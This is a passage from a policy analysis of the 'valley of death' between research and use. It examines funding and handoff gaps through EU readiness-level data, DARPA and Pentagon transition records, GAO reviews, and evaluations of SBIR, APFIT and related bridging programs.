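### European projects by readiness level

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research program, asks many of its projects to report a technology readiness level (TRL). Trucco, van Lopik and Zanobetti (2025), in *Scaling up ideas*, analyzed the answers for the European Commission. Projects that finished or expected to finish at TRL 5 to 7 had received €6.6 billion, or 68% of the money in the sample. Another 16% went to projects ending at TRL 8 or 9.

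How well funded the middle levels look depends on how the grants are sorted. When the same grants are sorted by starting level, about €6.2 billion went to projects that began at TRL 1 to 3 and only about €1 billion to those that began at TRL 6 to 8. Most projects climb two or three levels, and the figures don't divide a grant among the levels it paid for, so a project that goes from TRL 3 to TRL 5 can count as early or as middle.

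The sample covers only 16% of the program's projects, and holders of most basic research grants don't have to report a level. More than three-quarters of the projects were still running, so their final levels were forecasts. Grant holders reported or expected no progress for only 3% of the projects, which seems low for risky research. In a Commission survey of the officials who oversee the projects, 89% of respondents saw a risk that grant holders would overstate or understate their level.

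Even perfect figures would describe only what one public funder chose to support. The Commission often names a target level when it invites proposals. If it favors the middle of the scale because private investors avoid it, heavy public spending there could be a response to a gap rather than evidence that there is no gap. Trucco and colleagues were more concerned about the top of the scale and argued that the next program should spend more on technologies close to the market.

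In *Crossing the Valley of Death*, Islam (2017) used a survey of 88 European projects in micro- and nano-manufacturing, which makes extremely small structures and devices, and concluded that it confirmed a valley between laboratory and market. The projects all came from one field, so they may not be typical. To explain the valley, Islam emphasized that these technologies often had no direct link to market demand, rather than a lack of money, and thought they needed an intermediary to connect their developers with possible users.

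### A valley or a Darwinian sea

A project that stops after the laboratory may be a good one that couldn't find money or a weak one that people were right to drop. Branscomb and Auerswald's metaphor of a "Darwinian sea" of competing ideas fits the second explanation better. They thought the disorder of this competition was probably necessary, because nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work or which markets will exist, and it helps to have many people trying different things.

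Ferguson built on the image from their later article, *Valleys of Death and Darwinian Seas* (Auerswald and Branscomb, 2003). If all university inventions were ranked by risk-adjusted expected return, Ferguson argued, companies would adopt those above a certain threshold, and the valley would be just the "final resting place" of the rest. On this view, more development funding would lead companies to adopt a rejected invention only if it raised the expected return or reduced the risk.

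Ferguson's spending figures don't show whether selection is good or bad, since total spending could rise in either case. His threshold also depends on how much private value investors see in an invention, so an invention can fall below it because most of the benefit would go to other people or because investors have misjudged it.

Branscomb and Auerswald considered the market for early-stage capital inefficient, because investors can't properly assess the technology or the demand for it, and they didn't claim that it selects projects well. They described the survivors as "the creative, the agile, the persistent", which are qualities of the people more than of the technology. Bruce Griffing of General Electric gave an example at one of their workshops. His team was working on amorphous silicon for medical imaging, and he and his boss had to plead with the chief executive, Jack Welch, to keep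 the project going, against the wishes of the head of the medical systems business. Griffing doubted they would have succeeded without their federal research contracts, partly because Welch was impressed that outsiders were willing to pay.

The threshold also moves with the supply of money. American venture firms invested $17 billion in 1998, more than $100 billion in 2000 and $37 billion in 2001. The quality of new ideas can't have risen and fallen that fast. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems said in July 2001 that a couple of years earlier "even the bad ideas were getting capital", and that investors were now turning away good ones.

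Others doubt that a lack of money explains the valley of death. Hargadon's (2010) essay on clean-energy start-ups, *Into the Valley of Death*, compared running out of money to heart failure on a death certificate. Nearly every failed venture runs out of money, just as nearly every dying patient's heart stops, but neither fact explains what went wrong. Perhaps the market wasn't ready or the technology couldn't scale. Hargadon argued that knowledge and contacts are often scarcer than cash, and that public money can keep a badly planned company going without fixing it. Ellwood, Williams and Egan studied six technology projects and concluded that crossing the valley takes five separate innovation processes, which also suggests that money alone isn't enough.

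Hargadon's distinction is useful, but a lack of money can also cause the problems that seem to explain a failure. A technology that "couldn't scale" may have failed because nobody would pay for the pilot plant that would have shown how to scale it. A founder without the right contacts might, with more money, have hired someone who had them. To know whether the lack of money was a cause or a symptom, one has to know what more money would have changed.

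### Why counting failures doesn't help

More than 90% of university inventions are never adopted by companies, according to Ferguson. That figure is consistent with a funding gap, but also with most inventions not being worth developing. The number of technologies that fail also depends on how many projects start. If a government doubled its research grants and the extra money produced only weak inventions, many more technologies would fail in the valley of death, even though no good ones were lost.

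Comparing failure rates between stages has a similar weakness. Early projects should fail more often, because people know less about them. A high failure rate in the middle stages might mean that money is short there, or that this is the first time anyone has tested the technology seriously.

A better comparison is between projects that were about equally promising. Suppose a funder ranks 200 applications for prototype grants and can afford 100. The projects just above the cutoff should be very similar to those just below it, except that they get the money. If good projects lack funds, those just above the cutoff should build working prototypes much more often than those just below. If other investors already fund the good ones, the two groups should do about equally well. Economists have used this design to study several grant programs.

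The size of a grant's effect also matters. If a $1 million grant raises a project's chance of producing an operational prototype from 10% to 30%, five such grants produce one additional prototype on average, for $5 million. The grants are worthwhile if the prototype's social value, after any further costs, is more than $5 million, even if no private investor could earn that much from it.

Such a result would show that money is short at one stage, for projects near the cutoff. Showing that money is scarcest in the middle would require running the same comparison for earlier and later grants to see where an extra million dollars achieves the most.

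The comparison also has to follow projects beyond the prototype. If the winners build more prototypes but no more of their technologies come into use, the grants have only moved the failures to a later stage. Those projects may have lacked an organization willing to take them over.

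## Handoffs between developers and users

A handoff gap exists when no organization has the duty, budget and skill to take over a technology that its developers have demonstrated. The gap can stop a technology even when money is plentiful, because the people who control the money may want to spend it on something else.

In the early 1960s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, wanted American soldiers to carry a lighter rifle that fired a smaller, faster bullet. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001) reports that the agency spent about $500,000 on 1,000 AR-15 rifles to test in Vietnam. The Army could afford a new rifle, but its chief of staff preferred the heavier M-14 because the Army doubted that the smaller bullet had enough stopping power. The Pentagon adopted the AR-15 only after Robert McNamara, the secretary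 of defense, ordered a stop to M-14 production in 1963 and used the money to buy AR-15s. The AR-15 became the M-16, the standard American military rifle. DARPA's program probably cost less than $1 million, while purchases of the rifle came to $2 billion to $3 billion.

The Pentagon still has a lot of money for the middle stages. Its fiscal 2026 budget request included more than $40 billion for advanced components and prototypes, about twice what it requested for science and technology, according to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026). As with the national figures, particular projects can be short of money even when the total is large. And a team with a promising technology can't use any of this money unless some organization has requested it for the team.

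### From DARPA to a weapons program

Defense officials call it a transition when a technology passes from its developers to an organization that will use it or develop it further. Richardson found that about 60% of DARPA's transitions in the 1990s went directly to the offices that develop and buy weapons for the Army, Navy and Air Force. Another 30% went through companies that first spent a lot of their own money on the technology, and 10% went through the services' laboratories. Several people can refuse a technology even when it takes the direct route.

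Suppose DARPA pays a company to build a sensor that lets Army helicopter pilots see through dust, and the sensor works on a test aircraft. DARPA programs usually last three to five years, so the money then runs out. DARPA could extend the program, but its job is to create radically new technologies, and money spent perfecting the sensor can't go to the next idea. The program manager who knows the sensor best may also be about to leave. Richardson found that turnover among these managers was high, and that DARPA had few ways to keep promoting a technology after its program ended.

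The company could continue at its own expense, but it probably won't if the Army is the only likely customer and hasn't promised to buy anything. The DARPA technologies that companies did invest in were often ones they could also sell to civilians.

The obvious recipient is the Army office in charge of the helicopter. Its manager has to deliver an approved aircraft at an agreed cost and date, and a new sensor puts both at risk. Thomas (2023), writing from inside a Navy aviation center, points out in *Understanding the Valleys of Death* that managers' careers can suffer when their programs fall behind. The office may also have no lawful way to pay for the sensor. Congress appropriates money separately for research, purchases and upkeep, and a program already in production has much less research money than it did earlier.

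GAO's findings give such managers good reason to refuse immature technologies. In its 2006 report *Best Practices*, GAO found that the Pentagon routinely began weapons programs with risky technologies and tried to finish them while designing the weapon, which contributed to delays and overruns. Twenty years later, GAO reported that almost half of the programs on a supposedly fast track had started with immature technologies. The figure was 18 of 40 between 2018 and 2025, according to the security news site Inkstick, and seven of the eight programs now on that track still have immature technologies.

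To change the manager's mind, the sensor's supporters need a requirement, an approved statement that the military needs a capability it lacks. Army commanders may agree that dust is dangerous and still consider better radios more urgent.

Once the office has a requirement, it can propose a line in the budget. The Army's leaders weigh the proposal against everything else the Army wants, the Pentagon reviews the Army's plan, and Congress votes on the result. GAO found that almost two years can pass between the proposal and the arrival of the money. Officials can sometimes get funds sooner by moving them from another purpose, but in some cases they have to ask Congress. Thomas defends part of this rigidity, arguing that if officials could move money around easily, reviewing their plans beforehand would be less useful.

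During those two years nobody is paying the sensor's engineers to work on it, and some will take other jobs. The Army could avoid the wait by requesting the money two years before the demonstration ends. But it would then be budgeting for a technology that nobody had yet shown to work, which is close to what GAO criticizes.

All these refusals are reasonable, but together they can stop a good technology. If four parties have to agree, and each independently accepts 80% of worthwhile projects, only 41% of those projects get through.

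Readiness levels don't record whether anyone is waiting for a technology. A team at US Special Operations Command therefore devised a second scale, Transition Confidence Levels, which tracks the steps that researchers and buyers have taken to prepare for a handoff. Managers can rate each project on both scales to find those that are technically ready but have nobody to take them. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, recommends the method but gives no figures on whether it has led to more handoffs.

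### Two verdicts on DARPA

In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO looked at how well DARPA hands over its technologies. DARPA successfully completed 150 programs between fiscal 2010 and 2014, but GAO couldn't give a reliable transition rate because DARPA had defined and assessed transitions inconsistently. GAO instead studied a random sample of 10 programs.

GAO linked success to four factors. The two it considered most important were usually visible when a program began: the military or a commercial market wanted the technology, and DARPA had a sustained interest in the field. The other two, which appeared later, were working closely with the organizations that might take over the technology and achieving clearly defined technical goals.

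The importance of demand fits the idea of a handoff gap, since demand means that a likely recipient existed from the start. But GAO examined only ten programs, and it looked for the factors after it knew how the programs had ended. Ten programs are also too few to give a useful transition rate. If five had succeeded, the true rate for all 150 programs could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

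The results also depended on how each agency defined a transition. One DARPA program looked for ways to keep algae and barnacles off ships' hulls. DARPA recorded it as a transition because the work had gone on to further development, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog*, a news article about the study. GAO recorded it as a failure to transition because the funding had ended. Both could be right, because an organization can accept a technology and then run out of money for it.

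The Javelin antitank missile was a clearer success, though even with strong demand, its handoff depended on people willing to argue for it. It grew out of a DARPA project called Tank Breaker, which developed an infrared seeker and the idea of striking tanks from above. According to Richardson, the Army wanted such a weapon and was involved early, but its missile command favored a competing design. DARPA and its contractors, Texas Instruments and Hughes, kept arguing for their own design, which won a shoot-off.

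Richardson's overall verdict on DARPA was much more favorable than GAO's. Working under contract to DARPA, he and two colleagues listed 124 technologies that had passed to the military over about forty years, including stealth aircraft and the network that became the internet. About 50 of the transitions took place in the 1990s, or five a year. The team also followed 18 programs that began in fiscal 1991 and found that 12, or 67%, had produced a transition. Based on a study of product development in industry, they would have expected 18% to 25%.

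Richardson counted both technologies in fielded systems and technologies that a major development program had adopted but troops were not yet using. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' summary of *Transitioning DARPA Technology* therefore overstates their progress when it describes the technologies on the list as inserted into fielded systems.

The two verdicts differ mainly because Richardson was collecting successes, while GAO wanted to know what share of all completed programs succeeded. Richardson's team didn't try to document every failure, so its list of 124 technologies can't be used to calculate a success rate. DARPA received about $60 billion (in 2001 dollars) over those forty years, or roughly $480 million for each technology on the list. That may be a bargain, since the list includes the internet, but the average doesn't show how many good technologies never found a recipient.

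The 1991 group does yield a transition rate, because Richardson's team selected those programs without regard to outcome. But half of the 18 programs were either designed to insert a technology into military systems or run by a consortium with industry. Of these, 78% produced a transition, compared with 56% of the others. The team had also searched harder for transitions from 1991 than from other years, and its earlier list for the 1990s had missed half of the 12 transitions it found. DARPA may therefore have had many more successes than anyone had recorded. GAO and Richardson agreed that DARPA's records were poor.

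A high transition rate isn't necessarily a good sign. Richardson's team rated each technology's military impact from 1 to 3. The 1991 group averaged 1.33, compared with 1.52 for the whole decade, and the team suspected the 1991 programs had been less risky than usual. If Congress judged DARPA by its transition rate, DARPA could raise the rate by choosing easier projects.

This may be part of why the Pentagon resisted GAO's advice. GAO had recommended that DARPA assess transition plans at its regular program reviews, train managers more in transition, and share more technical data from finished programs. The Pentagon replied that DARPA already discussed transition throughout a program and trained its managers according to each program's needs. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

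In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a broader definition of transition, which includes putting a new system into service and passing a technology to industry or another government agency. Two years later it set up a group to track transitions. The broader definition makes transitions easier to count, but a technology can pass to a new owner and still never come into use. GAO found in 2013 that even most of the Pentagon programs that exist to pay for transition didn't follow a technology after it left them.

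### Who can make a service say yes

McNamara could overrule the Army because he had authority over its money. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversees DARPA, has no such authority. By law it supervises technology development across the Pentagon, but in the defense act for fiscal 2020 Congress removed its power to supervise how research money is allocated. Its officials told GAO for the 2026 report that when the services draw up their research budgets, the office sees only the main totals, generally has less than two weeks to review them, and has to rely on persuasion.

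According to these officials, military commands have asked several times for a technology that was ready, but no service had budgeted for it. Their example was the Joint Fires Network, which gives commanders from different services a shared picture of possible targets. Nobody knew which service should lead the work, so the research office led it with the US command for the Indo-Pacific. The Air Force is now taking it over.

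A service deciding whether to pay for such a network is in much the same position as a private investor. The network may be worth a great deal to the military as a whole but much less to the Air Force, which would have to pay for it with money it could spend on aircraft. So each service can sensibly wait for another to pay for it.

GAO wants Congress to let the research office certify the services' research budgets, as three other kinds of Pentagon office already do for areas such as testing and cybersecurity. Each service would submit its proposed budget by January 31, and the research office would decide whether it was adequate. If it wasn't, a Pentagon official would have to report this to Congress. The services objected that certification would cause delays and extra work and restrict their autonomy "to an unacceptable degree", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*. The research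 office, which is headed by the Pentagon's chief technology officer, supported the proposal.

Certification would make it more awkward for a service to turn down a technology, but the research office still couldn't order the service to adopt it. The office would also judge budgets with incomplete information. One of its officials estimated that its data covered only 70% to 80% of the services' technology projects. Air Force officials countered that the office already received more data than it could analyze.

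It is hard to tell how many technologies this weakness has stopped, because GAO relied heavily on interviews with officials who want more power and named few cases. GAO had also warned in 2006 that new procedures might achieve little if the Pentagon did not change people's incentives. A helicopter program manager who answers for cost and schedule has the same reasons to refuse a new sensor whether or not an official has certified the Army's budget.

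### Inventions that no division wants

Handoffs can fail even inside a company, where one chief executive is in charge of both the laboratory and the divisions that sell products. Branscomb and Auerswald described a corporate bias toward small improvements within the core business. If an invention falls outside that business, every division may refuse it.

Xerox had one good handoff and one bad one in the 1970s. Its research center in Palo Alto developed the laser printer and also built the Alto, an early personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display. Xerox made its money from copiers, and the laser printer was similar enough to a copier for the company to manufacture and sell it. It grew into a large business. The Alto didn't fit any existing product line. Xerox used it internally and gave some to universities, but never put it on general sale and didn't release a commercial successor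 until 1981. Xerox had the money to develop either invention, but the Alto was also expensive to build, so its poor fit with the company's products isn't the whole explanation.

A division manager who turns down an invention like the Alto may be making a sensible choice for the division. The new product needs different customers and a different sales force, and in its first years it would probably lower the profits the company judges the manager by. The invention can be worth much more to the company than to any one division, just as the Joint Fires Network can be worth more to the military than to any one service.

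The leading companies that GAO studied in 2006 had relationship managers who dealt with handoff problems between the laboratories and the product lines, while the Pentagon had no clearly defined transition phase. Relationship managers can help when a product line has some use for an invention, but otherwise the company has to find or create a recipient elsewhere. The newer approaches that Booz Allen Hamilton described for Branscomb and Auerswald include alliances with other firms, corporate venture funds, and turning the research operation into a separate business.

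### Telling a handoff gap from a funding gap

To developers, a handoff gap and a funding gap look much the same, because the money stops in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether giving the developer more money, without finding a new recipient for the technology, would change the outcome. For the AR-15, it almost certainly wouldn't have, because the Army would still have preferred the M-14 even if DARPA had tested ten times as many rifles. The Joint Fires Network also had a developer willing to pay for the prototype, but no military service to take it over.

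A funding gap is harder to distinguish from a handoff gap when the recipient objects that the technology isn't ready. Suppose the Army office rejects the dust sensor because nobody has tested it in extreme cold, and the tests would cost $2 million. If the office would accept the sensor after successful tests, the problem is a funding gap, even though the office first refused the sensor. If the office would turn down even a finished sensor that cost it nothing to develop, the problem is a handoff gap.

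Proving to potential users that a technology works for them can be expensive. DARPA spent nearly $200 million over more than 15 years on high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors. According to Richardson, 10% to 20% of the money went to early development, and the rest paid for testing the technology in particular applications so that the military could use it. With a smaller budget, the materials might have stopped at the laboratory stage, and potential users who were waiting for proof might have seemed uninterested.

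Some failures come from neither gap. The Navy's railgun had a sponsor and a likely user for most of the program, but its barrels wore out too quickly. The program to keep ships' hulls clean is harder to classify. Its funding ended after it had moved into further development, which suggests a funding gap, but the Navy might have found the money if it had wanted the technology badly enough.

A recipient may need its own money to adopt a technology, however well funded the developer is. If Congress gave the helicopter office $10 million to install and test new sensors, the office could accept the dust sensor without taking money from the aircraft it has promised to deliver. Giving the $10 million to the sensor's developers instead could produce a better sensor, but the office would still have no budget for installing it.

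## Bridging programs and their measured results

Bridging programs provide stalled technologies with money, a committed user, or an organization that will do the middle-stage work. Most provide more than one of these, so the table sorts programs by the main one.

| Program | Mainly adds | Who pays | Readiness level | Amount per project | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) | Money | 11 US federal agencies | TRL 1 to 7 at the Pentagon | About $150,000, then about $1 million | Only winners of the first award can compete for the second |
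| EIC Transition | Money | European Union | From about TRL 3 or 4 to TRL 5 or 6 | Up to €2.5 million | The project builds on certain earlier EU-funded research |
| Rapid Innovation Program | A user | Pentagon | From TRL 5 or 6 to at least TRL 7 (the goal from 2014) | Up to $3 million over two years | The project meets a stated military need |
| TACFI and STRATFI | A user | US Air Force and outside funders | After a second SBIR award | Up to about $2 million (TACFI) or $15 million (STRATFI) from the Air Force | Investors or government buyers put in matching money |
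| APFIT | A user | Pentagon | TRL 7 and above | $10 million to $50 million | A military organization endorses the project |
| Catapult centers | An organization | UK government and companies | Mostly the middle levels | Varies | A company or research team works with the center |

The European Innovation Council's EIC Transition program funds projects at the stage where Ford and his colleagues expected trouble, after public money for basic research runs out and before investors take over. But its grants usually end around TRL 6, so a successful team still has to find funding for an operational prototype. The first projects started only in 2022, so there has been little time to see how many of the technologies come into use.

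The UK government began setting up the Catapult centers in 2011. They give companies access to engineers and expensive test equipment in fields such as manufacturing, offshore energy and cell therapy. The government wanted each center's income to come in roughly equal parts from a core public grant, competitive research grants and business. The consulting firm EY reviewed the network for the government in 2017 and found uneven performance and little solid evidence of economic impact. A government review in 2021 was more favorable but still recommended better measurement. The impact is hard to measure because companies choose whether to work with a center, and those that do may already be more capable than those that don't. Focused research organizations also supply staff, by assembling a team for one technical project.

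### The Rapid Innovation Program

Congress created the Rapid Innovation Program in the defense act for fiscal 2011 to get new technologies, mostly from small companies, into weapons programs. Congress provided about $1.3 billion through fiscal 2015, although the Pentagon never requested the money. Companies sent in more than 11,000 short proposals, and about 4% led to contracts. Choosing the projects and signing the contracts took about 18 months, nearly as long as the two years allowed for the work.

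GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015) covers all 52 projects that were due to finish by July 2014. Of these, 44 had finished, and half of those had transitioned to a weapons program, another military user, a major contractor or the commercial market.

| Service | Completed | Transitioned | Worked, but no user committed | Needed more development or testing | Fell short of requirements or of rival technology |
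|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 17 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Air Force | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Army | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Other defense organizations | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 22 | 12 | 4 | 6 |

More than half of the projects that didn't transition had worked as planned but had no committed user. This looks like a handoff gap, though some of these projects had an interested user who couldn't pay. One was a Navy project to filter out interference in military radios. Officials failed to get money for it in the fiscal 2015 and 2016 budgets and were trying again for 2017. Only four projects stopped because they needed more development or testing, a problem that more money for the developer might have fixed.

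Technical success also wasn't enough across the wider program. The Pentagon expected 85% of the 175 projects funded in fiscal 2011 to meet most of their technical goals, but only half had a promise of future money from a user.

Every project that GAO reviewed had named a weapons program or possible user at the start. Naming one took little effort, and some users later lost interest or changed their priorities as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. The Navy and Air Force had mostly chosen topics by asking the offices that buy weapons what they needed, while the Army relied on its science and technology staff for the first three years. An Army official thought this might explain why fewer Army projects had funding commitments. The numbers are small, and the Navy and Air Force also managed their projects more closely, so the source of the topics may not fully explain the difference.

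### APFIT and matched funding

APFIT (Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies) pays for early production by small companies and companies new to defense work. Because it excludes technologies below TRL 7, a project has to get through the valley of death before it can apply. The funding supports selected projects until money from the ordinary budget arrives. In fiscal 2025 the program accepted 18 of 60 viable proposals, according to the Department of War (the Pentagon).

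The program grew quickly in 2026. Defense Daily's *DoD Awards First Round Of APFIT Projects Using FY '26 Funds* reports that the first awards from that year's budget came to more than $400 million, including a record $49.7 million for an Army command-and-control project. In July the Pentagon chose another 24 projects and, for the first time, six software products. *Pentagon Makes Final FY26 Selections Under APFIT Program* (Edwards, 2026) lists awards totaling about $549 million, for products ranging from jam-resistant navigation devices to injectable treatments for severe bleeding. Total awards since 2022 have passed $2 billion.

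The Department of War credits $935 million of earlier APFIT awards with more than $3.2 billion in follow-on investment, or about $3.40 for every dollar. That total includes commitments as well as signed contracts, and a military organization already backed every project before it got the money. The department also estimates that the program speeds up technologies by two years on average. If so, the military would probably have bought many of them later anyway. A small company may not survive a two-year delay, but the follow-on total doesn't show how many of the companies would have failed without the award.

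Companies that have already won a second SBIR award can apply to AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, for TACFI awards of up to about $2 million or STRATFI awards of roughly $3 million to $15 million. Each company has to bring matching money from a government buyer, private investors or both. The match tests demand by showing that somebody else is willing to pay for the technology. It also steers the awards toward companies that can already raise money, so a high success rate among the winners would be weak evidence that the awards helped.

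### What a 70% transition rate measures

The most quoted figure on bridging programs is that, on average, they report transitioning more than 70% of their projects. *Defense Technology Development* (GAO, 2013) produced it by reviewing 20 Pentagon programs that spent about $7.9 billion over three fiscal years. Individual rates ranged from 56% to 86%, but each program calculated its own rate, using its own time period and definition. Several programs, including SBIR, had no rate to report.

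The programs counted 545 transitions in fiscal 2010 to 2012. Of these, 348 went to programs that develop or buy weapons, and 76 went directly to troops. The other 121, or 22%, went to test centers, research organizations, companies and other recipients, often for further development. If the same split applied to all the projects behind the 70% figure, about 55% would have reached a weapons program or troops.

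SwampWorks, a Navy program for high-risk ideas, shows how much the definition matters. It reported a transition rate of 75%, but of the 56 transitions that it and a related experimentation program made in those years, 43 went to these other recipients. SwampWorks could count a project as a success if it showed that a risky idea was feasible enough for Navy researchers to take further. That is a sensible goal for such a program, but a technology can meet it and still be in the valley of death.

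Even technologies that join a weapons program often go unused. The Navy's Future Naval Capabilities program reported the highest transition rate, 86%, and was one of the few that tracked its technologies afterward. It delivered 155 products to weapons programs between fiscal 2006 and 2011. By the time of the review, 21% had reached the fleet, 35% were still with the weapons programs and 44% had failed to deploy. About a third of the products whose outcome was known had therefore reached the fleet. Other programs' rates may be higher or lower.

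GAO recommended that all the programs track longer-term results. The Pentagon replied that following hundreds of projects would take too much work and that it would keep measuring results "anecdotally". Five years later, GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. GAO had also asked the Pentagon to adopt a common definition of transition for SBIR projects and to collect better data on them. According to GAO, the Pentagon partly agreed but said the data would be difficult to improve.

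Better tracking still wouldn't show how many transitions a program caused. Suppose a program funds 100 early-stage projects and 40 transition, but 10 would have done so without its help. The program has added 30 transitions. The next year it funds 100 similar projects plus 100 nearly finished ones, 90 of which would transition anyway. Total transitions rise from 40 to 130, but the program still adds only 30.

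| Projects funded | Transitions with the program | Transitions without it | Transition rate | Transitions added | Cost per added transition, at $3 million a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 early-stage | 40 | 10 | 40% | 30 | $10 million |
| 100 early-stage and 100 nearly finished | 130 | 100 | 65% | 30 | $20 million |
| 100 nearly finished | 90 | 90 | 90% | 0 | None added |

Adding the nearly finished projects raises the transition rate from 40% to 65%, but it causes no additional transitions and doubles the cost of each one the program does cause. If the program funded only nearly finished projects, it would report its highest rate yet but cause no transitions, though it might make some happen sooner.

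However, readiness doesn't explain the differences among the programs in the 2013 review. Future Naval Capabilities accepted technologies as early as TRL 3, while the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, which had the lowest rate, started at TRL 6. Unlike the Navy program, the Army program tried to meet urgent needs within months, and a need may pass before the equipment arrives.

In its 2015 review, GAO found that mature technology and early commitment from a user help a project transition. About half of the Rapid Innovation projects it examined had started below TRL 6, and the program later asked for projects with more advanced technology. Following this standard advice will probably raise the transition rate, but it also favors the projects most likely to succeed without the program. The best candidates may be projects like the radio filter, where the user wants the technology but has no money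 for it yet.

### Energy companies just above and below the cutoff

*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) estimates the effect of SBIR grants by comparing companies that narrowly won them with companies that narrowly missed out.

The US Department of Energy runs a separate competition for each topic, such as solar-powered desalination. On average 11 companies apply and one or two win. Officials rank the applicants without knowing how many grants there will be, and a different office sets the number. A company ranked second might therefore win in one competition and lose in another for reasons unrelated to its quality. Howell used data on more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013.

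Phase 1 grants, worth up to $150,000 in 2013, pay for about nine months of work to prove a concept. Phase 2 grants, worth up to $1 million, pay for larger or later demonstrations over two years. The venture capital figures come from *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, an early draft by Howell (2014).

| Outcome | Effect of a Phase 1 grant | Effect of a Phase 2 grant |
|---|---|---|
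| Chance of later raising venture capital | Rises from 10% to 19% | None detected |
| Patents, weighted by how often others cite them | Up about 250% | Roughly doubled, but not reliably once earlier winners are included |
| Employees | Up 19% | None detected |
| Payroll | Up 29% | None detected |
| Revenue | Up 15% | None detected |
| Average wage | Up 11% | None detected |

The Phase 1 results are good evidence of a funding gap at the start of the valley, since the narrow winners did much better than the near misses. The grants also seem to have attracted private money, although critics of such programs often expect public money to replace it. If a $150,000 grant raises a company's chance of getting venture capital by nine percentage points, it takes about 11 grants, or $1.7 million, to produce one additional venture-backed company.

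A grant could help a company by paying for work or by showing investors that experts approve of the company. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell concluded that official approval probably wasn't the reason and that companies benefited because they could build and test prototypes. A shortage of money would also explain why the effects were larger for young companies and for those that had more trouble raising money, and why the effect on patents shrank by about 20% with each earlier SBIR award.

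The Phase 2 results are more surprising because these grants pay for work closer to the middle of the valley. If money were scarcest there, the larger grants should have helped at least as much as the smaller ones. Howell's method for Phase 2 was also more likely to overstate the benefit, because Phase 2 had too few applicants to compare only those near the cutoff.

But many of the most promising companies never applied for Phase 2. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners didn't, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of this research. The rules discouraged them, since a company couldn't change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors. The Phase 2 results therefore exclude some of the best companies, which had found private money. The early grant may have been enough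 to close the gap for the companies that didn't apply, and money may not have been the main problem for those that did.

The EU's SME Instrument copied the American two-phase design but had the opposite results. Its small first-phase grants generally had no detectable effect, while its larger grants increased investment and patenting. The right grant size may depend on what other funding a company can raise, and the American results are a weak basis for abolishing larger grants everywhere.

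The patents and revenue don't show whether a particular technology reached TRL 7. Howell couldn't link them to the work a grant had paid for and had no data on whether the technologies came into use. A company could use a grant to build a prototype, abandon it and succeed with something else. That would still be a good result for the company and perhaps for the public, but the technology the grant paid for would not have crossed the valley of death.

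### Open topics at the Air Force

Researchers can use the Air Force's SBIR program to test what happens when companies, instead of the government, choose the technology. The Air Force traditionally asked for very specific products, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it also began running "Open" competitions, where a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two types of competition.

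Their main sample consisted of 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Three evaluators scored each application independently, and the available budget determined the cutoff. The researchers compared companies around the cutoff in each competition and followed them until early 2023.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an Open award | Effect of winning a traditional award |
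|---|---|---|---|
| Any later Pentagon contract outside SBIR | 17% | Up 11 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Any later venture capital | 9% | Up 12 points | No significant effect |
| Any later patent | 11% | Up 9 points | Down 8 points (weak evidence) |
| At least two more SBIR awards | 3% | No effect | Up 9 points (weak evidence) |

The Open awards were worth about $50,000 for three months of work, compared with $150,000 for nine months for the traditional ones. That can't pay for much engineering, and the only deliverable was a report. During those months, companies looked for a part of the Air Force that might buy their product. Howell and colleagues think the award helped companies prove that their technology was useful to the military, which let them show investors a potential large customer. If they are right, the program mostly helped with a handoff gap, by helping companies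 find a possible user early.

Phase 2 money may still have mattered indirectly. About half of the companies that apply for a Phase 2 award get one, and the awards average about $830,000, so investors may back a company after Phase 1 because they expect the government to put in more. That could also explain why studies find little effect from Phase 2 itself, since investors would already have factored in the chance of an award. If so, cutting Phase 2 would make Phase 1 less effective.

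Open competitions attracted younger companies with fewer defense contracts, which might explain the difference. To check, the researchers looked at 507 companies that applied first to the traditional program and later to the Open one. Among these, winning an Open award raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract by 15 percentage points. Within the traditional program, awards on broader topics also led to more patents than awards on narrow ones. Both results suggest that the freedom to propose an idea helped, whatever the type of company.

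This seems to conflict with the results of the Rapid Innovation Program, where the services that started from stated military needs did better. The difference may be who stated the need. The Air Force's traditional topics came mainly from its research laboratory, and the Army's Rapid Innovation topics came from its science and technology staff, so in both cases researchers were guessing what buyers would want. The Navy and Air Force asked buyers directly for their Rapid Innovation topics, while the Open competitions had companies find buyers themselves.

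Howell and colleagues treat a later Pentagon contract as a sign that the military has adopted a technology. This is a generous measure, because the contract only had to be worth more than $50,000 and could be for a different product. One Open winner, the rocket company Aevum, received an award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. A $50,000 study is very unlikely to have produced that contract in two months. Such cases should occur on both sides of the cutoff, so they don't explain the average effect, but they make it less clear what the effect consists of. The true effect on contracts could also be much smaller or larger than the estimated 11 points.

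The later Open competitions let companies ask the Air Force to match outside money in Phase 2, up to $750,000. When the researchers excluded investments that the Air Force had matched, most of the effect of a Phase 1 award on venture capital remained. Matching may have contributed, but Open awards seem to have attracted investors without it. The researchers didn't evaluate the much larger STRATFI awards.

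### The small-business program in 2026

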